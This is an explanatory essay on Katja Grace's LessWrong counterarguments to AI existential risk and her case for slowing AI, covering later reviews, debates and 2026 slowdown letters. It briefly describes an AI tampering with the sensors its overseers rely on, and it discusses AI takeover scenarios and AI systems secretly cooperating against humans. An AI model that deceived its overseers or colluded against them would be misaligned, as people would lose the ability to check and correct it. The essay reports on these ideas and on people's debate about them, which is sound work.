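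They also distinguish between two kinds of small error. The harmless kind is small everywhere. If an AI's scores for outcomes are never off by more than some small amount ε, its favourite outcome can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because it can overrate its favourite by ε and underrate the best by ε. The dangerous kind is tiny in ordinary situations and huge in a few unusual ones. For example, an AI could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. Training that rewards whatever people approve of rewards this too, and more data of the same kind won't help, because the people giving approval are fooled. This is a serious problem for the analogy with faces, because humans are excellent judges of faces but not of complicated plans.

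Several commenters objected that Grace was answering a claim nobody made. They thought an advanced AI would obviously understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Another commenter pointed to a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky mocked the idea of training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves, which is roughly how AlphaZero later learned to play. So Grace had some basis for thinking that earlier writers underestimated what machines could learn, even if making an AI care about human values is the harder problem.

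The last objection in this group is that AI systems may have only short-term goals. A player who cares only about winning the current timed chess game, for example, has no reason to gather resources for next year. Jenner and Treutlein answer that a goal spanning a few years is long enough if an AI could take over the world within a year.

Around the end of 2022, van der Merwe and Stafforini interviewed Grace for *Future Matters*, their newsletter on existential risk, and asked which gaps in the argument mattered most to her own view. She had not heard a decisive argument on any of them, but singled out the question of how close AI's values would come to human values. She thought it plausible that the difference would be small compared with the differences between people.

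### Would smarter systems take over?

The third group of objections is the largest, with nine. Grace thinks individual intelligence gets too much credit in the common argument that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so something smarter would dominate humans. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, because he inherits what millions of others worked out. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. An AI somewhat smarter than a person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society.

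She admits that AI systems would probably absorb shared knowledge and coordinate better than people do. But much of a person's power comes from being able to own property, earn wages and hold office. If AI systems cannot do these things, and the proceeds of their work go to their owners, they may gain power slowly.

A related objection is that intelligence is one advantage among several, alongside money, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

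Grace answers the objection that humans are too similar in ability for such comparisons to reveal much by pointing to chess, where the gap between the best and worst players is large even compared with the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. A commenter pointed out that differences in chess skill depend heavily on practice, so they are weak evidence about the range of general intelligence. This weakens her evidence about income, which comes from a range of minds that is narrow compared with the gap between humans and a far more capable AI.

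The other seven objections in the group are shorter:

| Objection | Reasoning | World in which the gap matters |
|---|---|---|
| Humans will have AI tools too | An AI agent has to outperform people who use equally advanced tools. | Agents win at fast-moving tasks, but people with tools do most advanced science. |
| Trust | People cannot check an AI's values, which makes it costly to rely on even if it is harmless. | Employers give sensitive jobs to people with less agentic systems. |
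| Headroom | Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Forks are already nearly as good as they can be, and chaos limits weather forecasts. | Brilliant virtual prosecutors face brilliant virtual defence lawyers, and little changes. |
| Taking over is expensive | For most goals it is a bad plan. People who want romance do not start by conquering the universe. | AI systems maximise Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits, and people buy too much. |
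| Amount of AI thinking | AI systems that together match one von Neumann probably could not take over. A million civilisations' worth probably could. | AI does a tiny share of the world's thinking at first, and humans get decades of practice at controlling it. |
| Speed of improvement | AI that helps to build better AI creates a feedback loop, but feedback loops can be slow. | AI speeds up research about as much as earlier technologies did. |
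| Vague concepts | "Control", "power" and "alignment" have no agreed definitions. | The worry turns out to be confused, as fears of a "population bomb" did. |

Steven Byrnes thought most of the counterarguments in this group suggest that dangerous AI will come somewhat later, not that it will never come. He argued that if groups of humans achieve more than individuals, there will eventually be groups of AI systems too, perhaps trillions of systems that can copy themselves. He expected these systems to use tools as well, and to mainly need to trust each other once they run their own companies. Byrnes also disputed Grace's remark that rapid destruction of the world seems unlikely because nothing has ever done it. He thought small teams could already start many deadly pandemics at once, so the absence of such attacks mostly shows that no competent group is trying.

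Jenner and Treutlein similarly see no need to ask what a slightly superhuman AI could do, because they expect developers to keep building stronger systems until one can overpower humanity. Soares added that the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in living cells, shows how much power is available to a mind clever enough to design such machines.

A commenter on the Jenner and Treutlein response countered this by pointing out that the ability needed for a takeover rises as people get better at controlling AI and use some systems to watch others. Spain began its conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, and weapons have improved enormously since, yet no single soldier today can take over a country. Even groups of soldiers often fail, because people plotting a coup cannot be sure they can trust each other. On this view, the risk of a takeover depends heavily on whether AI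 systems would secretly cooperate against humans.

One of the response's two authors conceded that they had not addressed this well, but described how humans could lose control without any plot against them. They might nominally own the whole economy and still find it increasingly hard to get the results they want. The commenter wasn't sure this would be worse than the present, since people already live among companies and governments that can outwit them, and mostly benefit.

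*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* traces many of the disagreements to one about how fast AI will improve. If AI research by AI systems leads to an explosive rise in ability, laws about property and wages will not have time to matter. If the rise takes decades, many of Grace's objections in this group are strong. The post predicts an explosive rise. It adds that her point about the downsides of taking over has to hold for every superhuman system, because a single exception could be enough.

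### The argument applied to corporations

The sixteenth objection applies to the whole argument. Grace rewrites the three steps with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, their goals do not match human values, and their abilities far exceed any individual's. By the same logic they should take over and ruin the future, yet few people consider them an existential threat. Someone might answer that corporations are not smart or consistent enough, or that the people inside them hold them back. Grace replies that anyone making the case for AI risk then needs to include these factors and show that AI is different.

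Jenner and Treutlein identify such a difference. A corporation has a fairly small number of people, who only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate, so its abilities cannot keep growing until it outmatches humanity, whereas AI has no such obvious limit. Soares said much the same, adding that superintelligent corporations would need the right values. This repairs the argument but makes the whole case depend more on the third step, where the speed of AI progress matters most.

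One commenter accepted the comparison with corporations but drew the opposite lesson. Corporations are building advanced AI, the commenter argued, so anyone who warned five hundred years ago that corporations would eventually endanger life on Earth may have been right.

### Are the milder futures safe?

Grace concludes that "existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern", because enough of the open questions could turn out badly. But she does not see how anyone would come to think it "overwhelmingly likely".

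Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-time LessWrong writer, used her own sketches to argue against this. He suggested asking whether humanity would be secure in each sketched world and, if not, what stood in the way. Someone who collected all the obstacles might well conclude that disaster is overwhelmingly likely. His own estimate was 80%. Some of the sketched worlds do look temporary. In one, people keep AI systems poor and without rights, but the systems are so persuasive that people are constantly at risk of handing them power.

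But Dai's test may be too strict. Jenner and Treutlein's response also assumed that humanity must reach a secure state, and a reader pointed out that the yearly risk only has to shrink fast enough. If the risk is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the total over all time stays below 2%. Jenner and Treutlein's side accepted this as a weakness in their framing.

The size of the risk affects which gambles make sense. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain has little to lose from a desperate plan, but if the chance is 10%, a plan that angers allies or helps a reckless competitor could easily do more harm than good. A player's best move in the games from Grace's slowdown post also depends on the chance of disaster. The individual gaps in the argument matter for strategy too. If the first group of objections is right, keeping AI systems weakly goal-directed is a promising way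 to reduce the risk. If safety depends on AI systems lacking money and legal rights, decisions about those rights become part of AI safety.

### The verdicts on LessWrong

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, curated the post in November 2022. He disagreed with most of its arguments, or thought they left out major considerations that LessWrong had already discussed. He recommended it anyway because working through each objection had helped him develop his own views.

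Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the post for the 2022 Review on 12 January 2024. She called it "still one of the most comprehensive and clear resources" on arguments against x-risk and had sent people to it several times. She found the outline of the basic case and the objections about goal-directedness most useful, which had helped her think about what agency is and how AI might become dangerous.

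## Did these posts change the AI safety community's strategy?

Three people reviewed Grace's slowdown post for the 2022 Review, and all of them thought it had influenced others. In the longest review, the reviewer guessed that the influence was "very" large but found this hard to judge. They remembered "a pretty large shift" in strategy around the time the post came out, when they and many others took up slowing AI as a goal. A second reviewer wrote that the post went against the prevailing narrative and helped change it. The third called it "quite influential" but wrote the review only to get the post into the final vote.

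These reviewers watched the change happen, but they give little evidence that the post caused it. None of them names an organisation that changed its plans, or a project that began, because of the post. The first reviewer did change strategy, but says only that this happened at about the same time.

### Arguments that prove too much

The longest review is also the most critical. The reviewer ranked the post among the most important of 2022 and accepted most of its arguments. But they had felt very hesitant about the strategy when they read a draft about a year and a half earlier, and they now thought that hesitation had been partly right.

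The reviewer's reason was that technological progress has been the main cause of humanity's success, so anyone who wants to stop a technology needs an unusually strong case. A serious risk of extinction could provide one, but the reviewer saw support for slowing AI grow mostly out of complaints that it would put people out of work, violate copyright, spread disinformation or damage traditional romantic relationships. The reviewer argued that anyone who accepts these as reasons to stop AI should also oppose a great deal of other technology.

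The reviewer was tempted to use such arguments anyway. The reviewer thought that an alliance with people who care about jobs or copyright was probably a good idea, but that it is hard to work with allies for long without confusing their beliefs with one's own. The reviewer also worried that, with the subject now in public debate, it was too late for a sane conversation about that problem.

Readers had already argued about such alliances in the comments on Grace's post. One pointed out that movements for privacy, inclusion and digital democracy opposed the direction of AI development without needing to hear about extinction. Another replied that these movements would ask for privacy rules, not for a ban on spending $10 billion instead of $10 million on the chips for one model. This reader added that policymakers would not see why a privacy problem called for a limit on the size of models,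 and that companies could get around privacy rules by training on AI-generated data. A third reader, who had campaigned for digital privacy in the 1990s and had followed the field since, said the campaigners had failed to stop companies and governments from collecting everyone's data but had won limits on its use, and that their demands for fairness and transparency had shaped European and Californian law.

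That record suggests that allies can win real restrictions, though mostly on the things they care about. There is a little evidence on the forum itself for the reviewer's concern about honest reasoning. LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* page, which collects posts on the subject, lists 18 from 2024 and the first months of 2025. One user, Remmelt, posted 15 of them, mostly about lawsuits, copyright or a possible crash in the AI market. So some advocates did turn to arguments that have little to do with extinction. The forum's readers showed little enthusiasm for these posts. The most popular of the 15 had 50 points, compared with 551 for Grace's post. An August 2023 post by Mikhail Samin, which argued that advocacy for a pause might do net harm if it didn't focus on explaining x-risk, had 72.

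Another reader of Grace's post recalled telling Yudkowsky in July 2021 that they wished people could make dangerous research "really cringe". The reader remembered Yudkowsky answering that human psychology did not work that way, but had since come to disagree. They argued that genetically engineering humans is embarrassing in this society but could easily have been considered exciting, so the stigma must come from social circumstances that people can change. Grace makes the same point about coordination, so at least one person had become more hopeful about it, though the reader did not say whether her post was the reason.

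### The containment and pause posts

The idea had appeared on LessWrong eight months before Grace's post. In "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", from April 2022, the user lc compared AI risk to the threat Israel sees in Iran's nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences, but it also presses for sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to get nuclear researchers to defect, because delay is valuable even if Iran eventually gets a bomb. In this analogy, research on making AI safe is the missile defence. lc thought people who expected that research to fail should put much more effort into delaying AI, and was surprised to find the subject "quasi-taboo".

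lc had tried it on a small scale. EleutherAI, a research collective that released large language models for anyone to use, had many members who took the risk from AI seriously. lc joined its online chat, argued that its publications were bringing the danger closer, and debated with several members for about an hour. Some of them admitted that publishing one of their technical findings had been a mistake. Soon afterwards the group took several steps toward using its models for safety research, although it had already hinted at these plans. lc believed the conversation had helped but could not be sure.

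The comments show that some readers had changed their minds before Grace published. One had argued for years against trying to restrict AI research. This commenter reasoned that governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists almost unanimously agree on the harm, and that AI's only recognised experts worked in the industry, as if the world had petroleum engineers but no climatologists. The commenter therefore thought it best to win the industry over and avoid antagonising it. By April 2022 the commenter had abandoned this position, mainly because AGI was now expected around 2030 instead of around 2040, which left less time for persuasion. The commenter had also come to doubt that a ban would get easier as AGI approached.

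Others warned that a researcher who is told "you are killing everyone" will ignore the next person who brings up the risk, however good the argument. Several readers offered to help set up an organisation for the kind of outreach lc wanted, and one shared a spreadsheet to connect volunteers.

The containment post received two reviews. One reviewer called it "blindingly obvious" and said the idea had been outside the range of acceptable opinion for too long. The reviewer credited both the post and Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time* magazine with changing that, but noted that the post came first. The other reviewer was surprised that a post with nearly 650 karma had no review and wanted to get it into the vote. Two of the five reviews that the two posts received were therefore written mainly to satisfy the rules.

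Yudkowsky's article, which he posted on LessWrong as "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", came 6th in the 2023 Review, though LessWrong lists only one review of it. Posts on slowing AI have done well in the vote but received few written reviews.

### Testing the claim of influence

The order of events makes it hard to credit any single post:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
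| 5 April 2022 | lc publishes the containment post. |
| Mid-2022 | Grace shares a draft of the slowdown post. |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT. |
| 22 December 2022 | Grace publishes the slowdown post. |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much stronger model. |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. |
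| 29 March 2023 | *Time* publishes Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown. |

Opinion moved over these months. *Is It Time for a Pause?*, an essay by the journalist Kelsey Piper from 6 April 2023, described slowing AI progress as "a much more mainstream view than it was six months ago". Piper, who wanted to start slowing down immediately and slow further later, based this on conversations with people in Silicon Valley and policymakers in Washington. Both ChatGPT and Grace's post came out during those six months, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Many policymakers had seen ChatGPT, but probably few had read a long LessWrong post.

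In a note on another LessWrong post, *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, the writer similarly recalled after a year that most people had considered slowing AI impossible or undesirable, partly for good reasons and partly for reasons that "in hindsight looked pretty dumb".

The dates on LessWrong's page about slowing AI suggest that the open letter and GPT-4, rather than Grace's post, set off the wider discussion. If her post had done so, posts on the subject should have become common in January and February 2023. Six appeared within five days of hers, but five of those had 6 points or fewer, and the page lists only one more before the letter. It lists nine between 30 March and 17 April, half of the year's total of 18. This is a rough test, because the page omits posts that nobody labelled.

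Grace's influence is easier to find among people she knew. Of those 18 posts from 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote four and Jeffrey Heninger two, and Grace had thanked both for discussing or encouraging her slowdown post. Stein-Perlman's posts included a reading list and an analysis of when slowing AI helps and when it backfires. People later cited that analysis in arguments about a pause. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum also quoted Grace's passage on technologies that the world has declined to pursue, as evidence that restraint is possible.

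Grace's post may also be linked to the open letter. In her acknowledgements, Grace thanks 28 people by name, including Anthony Aguirre and Jaan Tallinn, two co-founders of the Future of Life Institute. This proves little about who influenced whom, because the institute had been worried about AI for years, and Aguirre and Tallinn may have given Grace ideas instead of taking them from her. But given this connection, the fact that other people wrote the letter is weaker evidence against her influence than it first appears.

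Grace's own account is ambiguous in the same way. She wrote in the post that dismissing a slowdown had recently come to seem like a mistake to "a bunch of other people" too, and that people had moved toward her views during the months she argued with them in person. If her arguments changed their minds, her influence began before publication, and the post's date is the wrong point from which to measure it. If they were already changing their minds for other reasons, as the commenter with the shorter forecast did, the post put into words a shift that was already under way.

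One sceptic seems to have changed their mind because of events rather than posts. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked Andrew Critch why governments would act together against frightening AI when they had not banned gain-of-function research. A review from the 2022 Review quotes that challenge, and the reviewer concedes in the first person that the past year had counted against it. Another reviewer spent much of 2023 talking to lawmakers and journalists and found them far more receptive to AI safety than expected, though probably fewer than one in ten did anything differently as a result. These changes made a slowdown look more practical to people who had never rejected the idea in principle.

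Grace's post probably made slowing AI easier to discuss among people who already worked on AI risk and gave them answers to the usual objections. The case that it caused the wider shift in 2023 is weak. That shift followed the release of two striking products and a public letter, and would probably have happened without the post.

### Why the vote cannot settle the question

Voters in the Review score a post's importance, and they can reasonably give a high score to a post that changed nothing. Some may have voted for Grace's post because it was right early. By January 2024, a pause was a familiar public proposal, which made a post that had defended the idea in 2022 look better.

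The vote and the reviews are not independent evidence either. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* explains that voters had to at least skim a post's reviews before settling their vote, so anyone scoring the slowdown post had probably just seen three people call it influential.

A post's rank in the Review can differ widely from its traceable effect. Raymond Arnold's "High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies" placed only 72nd in the 2022 Review. In a review of his own post, he wrote that he had spent about eight hours on it, had doubted it was worth the effort, and had not reached a clear model of how such organisations work. But he had reused the material in "'Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment' is organizationally hard", which placed 32nd in the 2023 Review. "Safetywashing" placed 20th, but a reviewer who had used that word every week or two for a year didn't know whether it came from the post.

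### From the pause debate to 2026

Once slowing AI became a respectable goal, the community began to disagree about how to pursue it. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collected essays on the question that September. Holly Elmore's essay argued for taking AI safety to the general public, whereas many people had previously favoured quietly persuading AI companies. Activists were also organising an international protest for October.

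Opponents thought a pause would hurt safety research. One argued this on the same forum by pointing to the period before OpenAI released the large language model GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose system to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical debate and toy experiments. This is a fair description of the period, but researchers would still have had GPT-4 to study during a pause that began after its release.

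Shah's objection, that a slowdown would hit careful companies hardest, has lasted longer. A commenter added that slowing only the leaders would also leave more companies competing at the front. A pause supporter replied that this mattered less because the leaders were so far ahead, especially if dangerous AI was only about ten years away. A reviewer of a different 2022 post objected that pause proposals almost always covered only the largest training runs, even though better algorithms had contributed about as much to AI progress as more computing power and data, and much more on hard tasks.

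By 2026, people inside the AI companies were calling for preparations for a slowdown. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support international work on the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. The signers' main concern is that AI systems will take over AI research and improve themselves faster than governments can respond. The signers include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence lab. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the number of signers above 1,200 and reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had spoken of discussing the "need"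 to slow down.

This partly tests two predictions from the debate over Grace's post. Byrnes had feared that campaigning for regulation would turn AI researchers against the safety community, but after years of such campaigning, more than a thousand of them still signed. Grace had guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown. Several of these leaders now say publicly that a slowdown may be necessary, but according to Axios, no company believes it can slow down alone. Her guess looks too optimistic unless the leaders can also be sure that the others will slow down too.

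The letter is an attempt to solve that problem, and it addresses the objection about careful companies. Fortune (2026) describes its aim as a system that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some experts compare this to nuclear arms control, which also relies on inspection and on limits that bind both sides. Earlier that month, a report covered in Axios' *First look* (2026) had called for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The report cites loss of control over AI, job losses and the concentration of power, much the same concerns raised in the longest review of Grace's post.

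Many people still believe that any pause would hand China the lead. The US government has shown that it can interrupt AI companies for its own reasons. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. This may not count as slowing AI by Brundage's definition, because a company can keep improving its systems while customers can't use them. The letter asks for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for an immediate one, so people who disagree about whether to slow down now can still sign it.
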